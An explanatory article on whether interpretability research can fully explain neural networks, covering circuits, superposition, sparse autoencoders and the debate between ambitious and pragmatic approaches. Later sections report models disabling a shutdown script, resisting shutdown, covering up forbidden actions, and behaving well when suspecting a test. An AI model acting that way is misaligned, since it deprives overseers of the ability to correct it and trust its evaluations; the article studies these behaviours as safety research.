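# Whether interpretability research can explain a neural network as a whole

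## What it means to explain a network as a whole

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have explained many parts of many networks this way, but nobody has yet explained a large network as a whole. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, and even about what would count as success.

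Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can read every number that defines it and record how each internal part responds to any input, but this information does not by itself explain the network. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (April 2025) compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they could completely describe a trained network and its computations, but that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

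### Weights, activations and training

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each of its units, called neurons, takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation, and it changes with the network's input, while the weights stay the same. Most networks arrange their neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer feed the next.

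A network with only ten weights illustrates this. It comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released in January 2026. The network reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to identify which is the second-largest, meaning the smaller. ARC also worked out a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. It has two neurons, A and B, which both start at zero. When a number x arrives, the new A is x − A + B and the new B is A − B − x, with any negative result replaced by zero. After the second number, the network gives the first position a score of A − B and the second a score of B − A, and its answer is the position with the higher score.

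| Numbers read | A and B after the first number | A and B after the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 | first (3) |
| 5, then 3 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 2 | −2 and 2 | second (3) |
| −5, then −3 | 0 and 5 | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 | first (−5) |

Normally nobody chooses a network's weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. For a large language model, the example is a snippet of text and the right answer is the next word. Such a model has billions or even trillions of weights, and the process repeats trillions of times. People design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, so researchers have no blueprint of the trained network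 to consult.

### Features, circuits and ways of checking them

Researchers usually look first for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. As the picture rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding while the neuron with the next orientation starts.

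Not every neuron has one such job, which makes a network harder to explain. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues traced one way such mixtures arise. One layer has a clean car-detecting neuron, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them, which causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. For large language models, the idea remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

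If features overlap in this way, the natural unit is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. Researchers look for such directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. They hope that each entry is one feature. One list might contain an entry for cats, while a longer list might have separate entries for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses this splitting as a possible flaw of the method. Neither list is obviously the right one, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes features found this way as underdetermined, because they are not a unique decomposition of what the network does.

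A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an unusually clear one. OpenAI researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with most of the weights held at zero. They isolated the parts that close a quoted string in Python code with the correct mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type, and later parts reproduce the opening type at the end of the string.

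The standard way to check such a claim is ablation, which means removing a component or overwriting its activation and seeing how behaviour changes. With B held at zero, ARC's two-neuron network still answers correctly for 3 then 5, but for 5 then 3 both scores are zero, so it gives no answer. A related technique transplants activations between inputs. Suppose a researcher records a component's activation on "the capital of Italy is", inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is", and sees the answer change from Paris to Rome. The component then matters to the difference between the prompts. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the experiment doesn't show how the model handles whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation can also mislead because other components sometimes take over the missing one's work, which researchers call self-repair.

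All these checks test faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people read the texts that most strongly activated a direction and said what the direction meant. Their answers varied greatly depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, asks for evidence that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. To test sufficiency, Gao's team at OpenAI replaced all activations outside their circuits with average values and checked that the behaviour remained.

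### Four things that "explaining a network" can mean

Someone who claims to have explained a network might have explained one output, one behaviour across many inputs, each component separately, or how the components together produce everything the network does. ARC's two neurons are enough to show that these are different achievements.

Explaining one output means tracing a single answer back through the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Dallas, then for Texas, and combined Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. In the small network, a person could account for every number in the row for 3 then 5. That person would also have good reason to believe that B does nothing, since it stays at zero throughout,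 but B determines the answer in the next row.

An explanation of a behaviour has to cover a whole class of inputs. Whenever both numbers are positive and the second is larger, A holds the difference, B stays at zero, and the first position wins. This is true of infinitely many pairs and remains true if B is ablated, but it does not cover pairs in which the second number is smaller or the numbers are negative. Barez and colleagues find the same division in the literature, where some groups trace circuits for a single query and others look for the circuit behind a capability. Researchers studying a capability define the behaviour by a set of example queries, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set. This test does not measure what the same components do on other inputs.

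*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 paper, starts from the finding that components can have different functions on different inputs, and asks whether researchers can understand individual weights across the full range of training text. B also has more than one function. After the first number, it stores the size of a negative value, and after the second, it stores how far the numbers have fallen. A does the same for positive values and rises. A person could have a correct and complete description of both neurons and still not know what the network does. Reversing the signs of the four weights that lead to the scores would make the network name the larger number without changing either neuron's activations on any input, so the same description would fit both networks.

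The catalogue doesn't show how the parts combine, but a few lines of algebra do. If the network reads a and then b, A − B equals a after the first number, whatever the sign of a. When b arrives, A becomes b − a and B becomes a − b, with the negative one set to zero. The scores are then b − a for the first position and a − b for the second, so the network picks the first number exactly when it is the smaller. This covers every pair of unequal numbers. A complete account is an explanation of this kind, which covers everything a network computes, on all inputs, in terms people can use.

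The algebra is easy with ten weights. ARC also studied a trained network with 432 weights and sixteen neurons, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out what five of the neurons approximately compute. For instance, one tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last, and others track the largest number with one candidate left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, or derive the trained network's accuracy from its parts, so it had a good method for the task without fully knowing the one the trained network uses.

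### A working test of understanding

A person who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do in new cases, explain why, and say in advance what an intervention will change. Sharkey and colleagues adopt a similar definition of understanding: the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Someone who has followed the algebra above can easily predict that −7 followed by −2 will yield the first position, explain why, and say in advance that deleting A will leave the network with no answer for 3 then 5.

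Any one of these abilities is easy to achieve without the others. A copy of a network predicts the original perfectly, but nobody learns anything from it. The readers of BERT's activations easily produced explanations. Intervention can also succeed with only partial understanding. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but that this does not show the direction fully captures how the model represents refusal. Philosophers use "grasping" for the step from holding correct information to seeing how it fits together and being able to use it, and the three-part test is a rough way of checking for that.

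ARC has proposed a stricter definition, under which explaining a network means deducing from its structure how well it performs, without simply running it on samples. ARC then counts the total surprise in bits, which comes from every check in the deduction that could have come out otherwise and from whatever remains unexplained about the network's performance. The network is fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For the trained ten-weight network, ARC counted about 40 bits (14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for a set of comparisons and about 22 for two near-equalities) and judged that this plausibly meets the standard. ARC's deduction went through the network's cases one by one. In a much deeper network, the number of cases would grow exponentially until such an explanation contained more surprise than the weights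 themselves, so the definition would usefully rule it out, however accurate it was.

Few others use this standard, and it does not require that a person be able to follow the deduction. Gao concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Claims about how much of a real model researchers have explained therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

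### The turn to small circuits

The most influential argument for studying a network's parts is *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in March 2020 while at OpenAI. *Zoom In* says that most interpretability work aimed at simple explanations of an entire network's behaviour. It proposes treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study, much as biologists began to study cells once microscopes made them visible.

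"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents three claims as speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks; weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The essay compares these with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

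They chose small subgraphs largely because claims about them are easier to test. It is, they wrote, "very difficult to make robustly true statements" about a whole network's behaviour, and hard even to formalise what the interesting statements would be. They suspected that this was why people so often judged interpretability methods by their usefulness and seldom by whether they led to true statements. A researcher who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits the weights, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation. If the circuit is small enough, claims about it become a matter of mathematical reasoning.

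Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons they call curve detectors do detect curves. For example, images optimised to excite these neurons contain curves, and artificial curves excite them only near the expected orientation. The weights that link an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive values in that grid trace a curve. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, from their explanation alone, and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones. They found larger structures too, such as a circuit across four layers that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways. These pathways inhibit each other and then feed neurons that respond to both orientations. This is strong evidence about particular circuits in one vision model. But the researchers did not know what many of the smaller weights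 into the curve detectors were for, and they had only what they called anecdotal evidence that the same features recur across networks.

The essay also acknowledges that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about what a model does. It suggests that, with sufficient effort, researchers could probably break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. It presents this as a hope, without working through an example, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that hope was reasonable.

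Gao thinks it was, and argues that researchers should still aim to fully understand how networks work, by finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disappointed with its progress, has moved away from that aim and now judges its work by results on specific practical tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes training AI assistants that hold the complete understanding themselves and answer people's questions about the network. ARC wants algorithms that deduce a network's properties from its structure, and accepts that the result may not count as "interpretability". Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network may have no compact description, and that people should concentrate on the rules of training, which can be described compactly.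 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a theory of learning should complement the study of trained networks by explaining how their mechanisms form. A commenter on Gao's essay objected that no human could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. One possible answer is that a community of researchers might together understand a system that no single member fully understands.

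## The case for seeking a complete account

Gao published a defence of seeking full understanding in December 2025, the same month that Nanda explained why Google DeepMind's team had turned away from that goal. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Gao accepts that less ambitious methods can bring more immediate value, but argues that they are poor at distinguishing between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and that their findings may not hold for future models.

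A model that answers honestly in every test might be honest, or it might be scheming, which means behaving well for now to pursue aims that its developers would reject. Gao compares studying such a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, where the programmer displays one value per run, forms a guess and tries again with another value. Each run yields only a few bits of information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong. A debugger, which pauses the program and displays its internal state, can expose many false assumptions at once, including some that the programmer never noticed making.

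This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for understanding all of it. A programmer with a debugger usually inspects only the part where the fault seems to be, and one critical reader told Gao that a vision for debugging would look quite different.

The argument about future models is a stronger reason to seek deep understanding. Gao expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to look very different from current systems. Gao compares many pragmatic safety methods to fixing faulty software by switching settings until the fault disappears, which leaves people with no idea when it will come back. Gao thinks some of these methods will certainly break. Someone who knows why a method works can tell which changes to a model would make it fail.

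### Progress by stricter tests

Gao thinks researchers can pursue full understanding without first defining it. AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence, by using imperfect benchmarks and replacing them as flaws appeared. Interpretability researchers could do the same with measures of how good an explanation is.

Existing techniques have plenty of room to improve. The strongest measures researchers can come up with give every one of them a score of exactly zero, Gao says, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao's team used one of the weaker tests, replacing everything outside a circuit with average values. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If they believe a signal carries only the type of a quotation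 mark, they can copy that signal from any other text with the same type of mark, and the model's output should stay the same.

Gao takes the zeros as a sign that the field has not run out of things to measure. But a measure that gives every method zero cannot show whether any of them is getting closer, so evidence of progress has to come from the weaker tests. Gao also thinks few researchers want to write a paper that explains a familiar kind of behaviour more rigorously, because the result looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao wants the field to give much more credit for rigour.

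The next milestone would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, the 2018 language model that began OpenAI's GPT series. Gao's team has found much simpler circuits in weight-sparse models than researchers found in ordinary models in 2022. But random neurons in the weight-sparse models are still much harder to interpret than the neurons in those circuits. Gao hopes better measures, and methods tuned to score well on them, could eliminate that difference.

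Gao thinks an interpretable GPT-1 would be valuable because a method that makes few assumptions about what researchers will find can reveal patterns that recur inside networks. The model would be far smaller than current ones, and the method that produced it might never work on a large model, but researchers could build those patterns into methods that need less compute, use them to make an interpretable GPT-2, and continue from there. In the meantime, they might link a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of text, and so explain a small part of a model that people use.

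### Weights as a compiled program

A debugger helps most when a program has readable code and named variables. Nobody has written a trained network this way, but Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and was lead author on *Zoom In*, thinks researchers can recover something similar from the network.

A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, a long series of machine instructions that is very hard to read. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary. Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that interpretability researchers face almost the same task. ARC's two-neuron network, which picks the smaller of two numbers, illustrates the parallels.

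| Ordinary program | Neural network | ARC's two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights | The values +1 and −1 |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture | Two neurons that read one number at a time and replace negative totals with zero |
| Contents of memory | Activations | The values of A and B at each step |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | A − B, which equals the first number after one step |

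The comparison suggests how people could understand a network without checking every input. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, so even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. Programs also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but people can understand them because the code is much shorter than a list of the outputs for every input. The algebra for ARC's network has the same advantage, since a few lines cover infinitely many pairs. Olah points out that a network's weights are also a finite description, and that people have often managed to understand very large binaries, such as compiled operating systems.

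Researchers cannot read a network's weights without knowing which features the weights connect, so if superposition hides the features, they cannot read the weights either. Similarly, an instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Olah therefore considers features more fundamental than modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be much harder.

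An explanation of a network could be long even after researchers recover its code. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) says that "the weights are the code" once researchers know which features they connect. A car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and Olah thinks it has no simpler explanation. Olah suspects that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel. Even if the task is extremely hard, it may be possible, and researchers could start with small parts and gradually extend them.

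Olah also has a demanding standard for understanding part of a network. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he describes starting with all the weights at zero, writing in new ones by hand, and putting the result into the original network in place of the part it imitates. Research on curve detectors met much of this standard. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at the time had about 50,000 weights.

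A person who can write the weights for part of a network by hand has an explanation precise enough to run, which rules out many vague explanations. But handwritten weights are good evidence only if they reproduce how the original part responds, including its mistakes. Good performance on the task is not enough. ARC's handmade network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers was more accurate than the trained one, but ARC could not match most of the neurons between the two networks.

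### Why explaining outputs one at a time falls short

Philosophers have argued for the same aim by pointing to what other kinds of explanation leave out. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI research, in which researchers develop separate methods for separate needs. LIME, for example, fits a simple stand-in model to show which features of an input mattered most to one classification. Other methods show what would have had to be different for, say, a rejected loan application to succeed.

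Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but argue that no number of such explanations reveals how a system works as a whole. Safety depends partly on how a system behaves in untested situations, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. People therefore need to know how the system's parts work together to produce its behaviour.

One example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit in CLIP's classification. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and words. One responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and words for yellow things, such as "lemon" and "banana". Neurons like these make the mistake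 easy to explain, and someone who knew about them could have predicted it.

The life sciences have strategies for making such discoveries, and Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to coordinate them in the same way. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions, find the part that performs each one, test the parts by experiment and try to rebuild the whole from them. Kästner and Crook's main example, the work on InceptionV1, followed this pattern. Researchers traced how simple edge filters develop into lines and early curves, which combine into full curve detectors, and ended with the handwritten version of those detectors.

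The CLIP example shows that researchers can use knowledge of a model's internal parts to predict failures that ordinary tests miss. But one kind of neuron was enough to explain the mistake, and most of CLIP could have stayed unexplained. Kästner and Crook say that fairly abstract descriptions will often be enough, and that researchers need not explain a model down to its weights. An account of "the whole" in their sense describes how a system is organised, which is less than everything it computes on all inputs. Their argument supports explaining more than single outputs, but it does not show that anyone needs a complete account.

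### Anthropic's "MRI" and its priorities in 2026

Anthropic was the company most publicly committed to full understanding. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the field had long been trying to create something like a very precise MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The long-term aim was a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as doctors use scans before and after treatment. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

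Fully explaining how a model works is a different goal from detecting most of its problems. Doctors can find a brain tumour with a scanner without being able to explain how the brain works. Anthropic's 2027 target was for detection, and it could be met while most of the model remained unexplained.

In 2026, Amodei was still arguing for interpretability partly on the grounds that, by looking inside a model, researchers could in principle work out what it would do in a situation they cannot test. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a weakness that will make it break down next month. He lists interpretability as one of four defences against AI systems that turn dangerous, alongside better training, monitoring with public disclosure, and coordination across industry and society. Anthropic was also using interpretability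 to audit new models before release.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

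Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now helps investigate why. These developments make practical work more urgent, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible. Olah had allowed for less ambitious goals in the 2021 interview. If researchers could not understand a powerful model completely, they might still understand one important aspect of it, such as whether it was being manipulative, or at least catch some of its problems.

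The ambitious aim still has supporters. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, argued in a 26,000-word 2026 blog post that networks may be easier to read than people had thought. The post drew praise and scepticism from other researchers. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a start-up that OpenAI has talked to about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

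### What has to be true

The ambitious programme can succeed only if networks contain structure that people can recover, the same patterns recur often enough to save work, and the methods scale to large models.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the assumption about structure most explicitly. The world has regularities, and training data inherits them. A network that does well on new data must have captured some of these regularities, so its behaviour has a shorter description than a list of all its answers. In the same way, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. On this view, which they call the Explanatory View, the network's internal computations already amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

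Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define an explanation as faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The rule "choose the smaller number" gives the same answers as ARC's two-neuron network but fails this test because it leaves out A and B. The step-by-step algebra passes, but so does an exact copy of the network, which explains nothing. So they also want explanations to compress the network's behaviour in ways that help people understand it.

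People might not be able to understand the structure even if it exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call ideas that a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms "alien concepts". They call the opposite assumption Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, given enough time and good tools, while in its weak form they can understand most of it. A complete account needs at least the strong form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They also accept that some networks may simply memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts.

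Vision models offer some encouraging evidence. Olah's team initially could not make sense of certain neurons in InceptionV1. Olah explains that these turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to keep inventing concepts in this way, as biologists have done. A few successes can't show that every concept in a large language model will be as easy to learn.

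Recurring patterns, which Olah calls motifs, would greatly shorten the work of explaining a network. Suppose ten curve detectors in one layer, each with its own orientation, feed ten in the next. A separate grid of weights connects each pair, making 100 grids. If each grid depends only on the angle between its two curves, apart from being rotated to match their orientation, ten descriptions cover all 100. Olah shows weights in InceptionV1 that rotate with their features in this way.

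If patterns recur across networks, researchers could also apply what they learn from one network to others. Olah reports finding curve detectors in every vision model the team examined. Language models have a recurring component called the induction head. If "Leonhard Euler" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Leonhard" again, an induction head finds the earlier use and copies the word that followed it, "Euler". These heads form so suddenly in training that they cause a visible bump in the curve that tracks the model's errors. This is better evidence for recurrence than *Zoom In* had, but it covers only a few common components, and rarer ones may differ more between models.

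The premise about scale has the least support. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Researchers would need between six and seven successive tenfold reductions to bring a model of that size down to the scale of the curve circuit. In the 2021 interview, Olah suggested that large models might be easier to understand in some ways, that larger structures could be built up from circuits, and that society might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough. Olah later added automation by AI to these reasons, and was more worried about superposition than about size.

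Sparse autoencoders have since made some progress on superposition. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. One of Gao's supporters argued that a line of research is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its present results look very limited. Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", but argues that the search is worth the large risk because success would be very valuable.

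## The case against seeking a complete account

Critics reject Gao's bet on full understanding for quite different reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects other work to make AI safer sooner, which could be true even if a complete account were possible. Some researchers doubt that any explanation short enough to understand could cover what a large network does. Others think researchers should focus on how training shapes a network.

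### Google DeepMind's change of course

The team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in 2025 it turned to pragmatic interpretability, which aims only at partial understanding. Nanda recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model whose solution would be evidence of progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

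Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and test a change to its instructions, without looking inside the network. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it treated finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown as conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

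Nanda gives several reasons to think complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. Superposition may spread features across layers as well as neurons. Models increasingly write long chains of reasoning, use outside tools and respond to the results, so a full explanation of how a model produces one word would cover only a tiny part of what it does. Sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce part of every activation, and larger ones capture concepts that smaller ones miss. Self-repair makes the results of ablations hard to interpret. Researchers can train networks that are easier to interpret, but Nanda sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for leading models.

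These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but none of them shows that the goal is impossible. Nanda says the team "can't rule out" that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment, and calls it one bet among several. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who introduced it by saying that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Even in that interview, part of the problem was a lack of time, because competition might push companies to deploy human-level AI before researchers could understand it. Wiblin also suggested in the introduction that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would still help if developers combined it with other safeguards.

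The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in two to five years. Someone who expects AGI to take longer has less reason to share these priorities. But Nanda argues that regular feedback from practical tasks would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

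The team learned much of this from its own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. At first, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but Nanda says the researchers could not tell whether a smaller error made the method more useful.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. They compared such probes with ones that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

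The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests to a version of Google's Gemma 2 model. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They made others harmless by asking only for a word count of the request. A further 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks and new harmless versions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

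The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of examples. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it had to use the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

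Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the ordinary probe combined many concepts. Or the concept might exist and the autoencoder might have missed it. Either way, autoencoders are a poor choice for this task, but only the second possibility is evidence that they would leave gaps in a complete account.

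The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless examples came from sources with different formatting, and a probe could partly tell them apart by details such as closing brackets. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that autoencoders are good for finding explanations that researchers had not thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. Even this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

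A complete account requires discovering things nobody was looking for, so failure to detect a known concept is not the most relevant test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested discovery more directly, using artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but this result is worse for the ambitious programme than the probe results are. It counts against one method, though, and the programme could continue with a better one.

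### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda's favourite example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended partly on suspecting a test.

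Anthropic's researchers investigated by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. To find one such direction, they subtracted the model's activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed this direction as the model responded to the 100 scenarios. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives results for 14 directions that the researchers suspected of representing fiction or testing.

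| Model and intervention | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most of the suspected directions suppressed | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective directions suppressed | 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random autoencoder features suppressed | 0% |
| The earlier Sonnet 4, unchanged | about 11% |

Anthropic had found a serious weakness in its tests without explaining much of the model. Nanda points out that a direction from a single pair of prompts was enough, and that autoencoder features did no better despite years of work. Autoencoders still contributed to the investigation. Anthropic compared the finished model with an earlier stage of training and found that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active on these scenarios. Ten of the 14 directions were autoencoder features. This fits Nanda's view that autoencoders are best at suggesting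 what might be going on.

The 8% figure does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Suppressing the directions raised misbehaviour to only a few percent on a test of research sabotage, and misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test involving financial crimes. The directions might also have mixed information about tests with information about good conduct, which Anthropic considered unlikely but could not rule out. The results with random features make it less likely that just any disturbance of similar strength would have had the same effect.

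Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand the mechanism, and suggested tracing circuits to find it. Partial understanding was therefore enough to show that the original result was unreliable, but not to produce a reliable one. That would require better explaining how signs of a test affect the model's behaviour, which is still much less than explaining everything the model does. The problem remained in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

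### What task-based research might miss

One reader objected that researchers can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda concedes that open-ended research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it because they find it satisfying. As a compromise, Nanda's team lets people explore freely for about two weeks, then asks them to find a task that confirms what they have learned. They can continue without one, but they must deliberately choose to.

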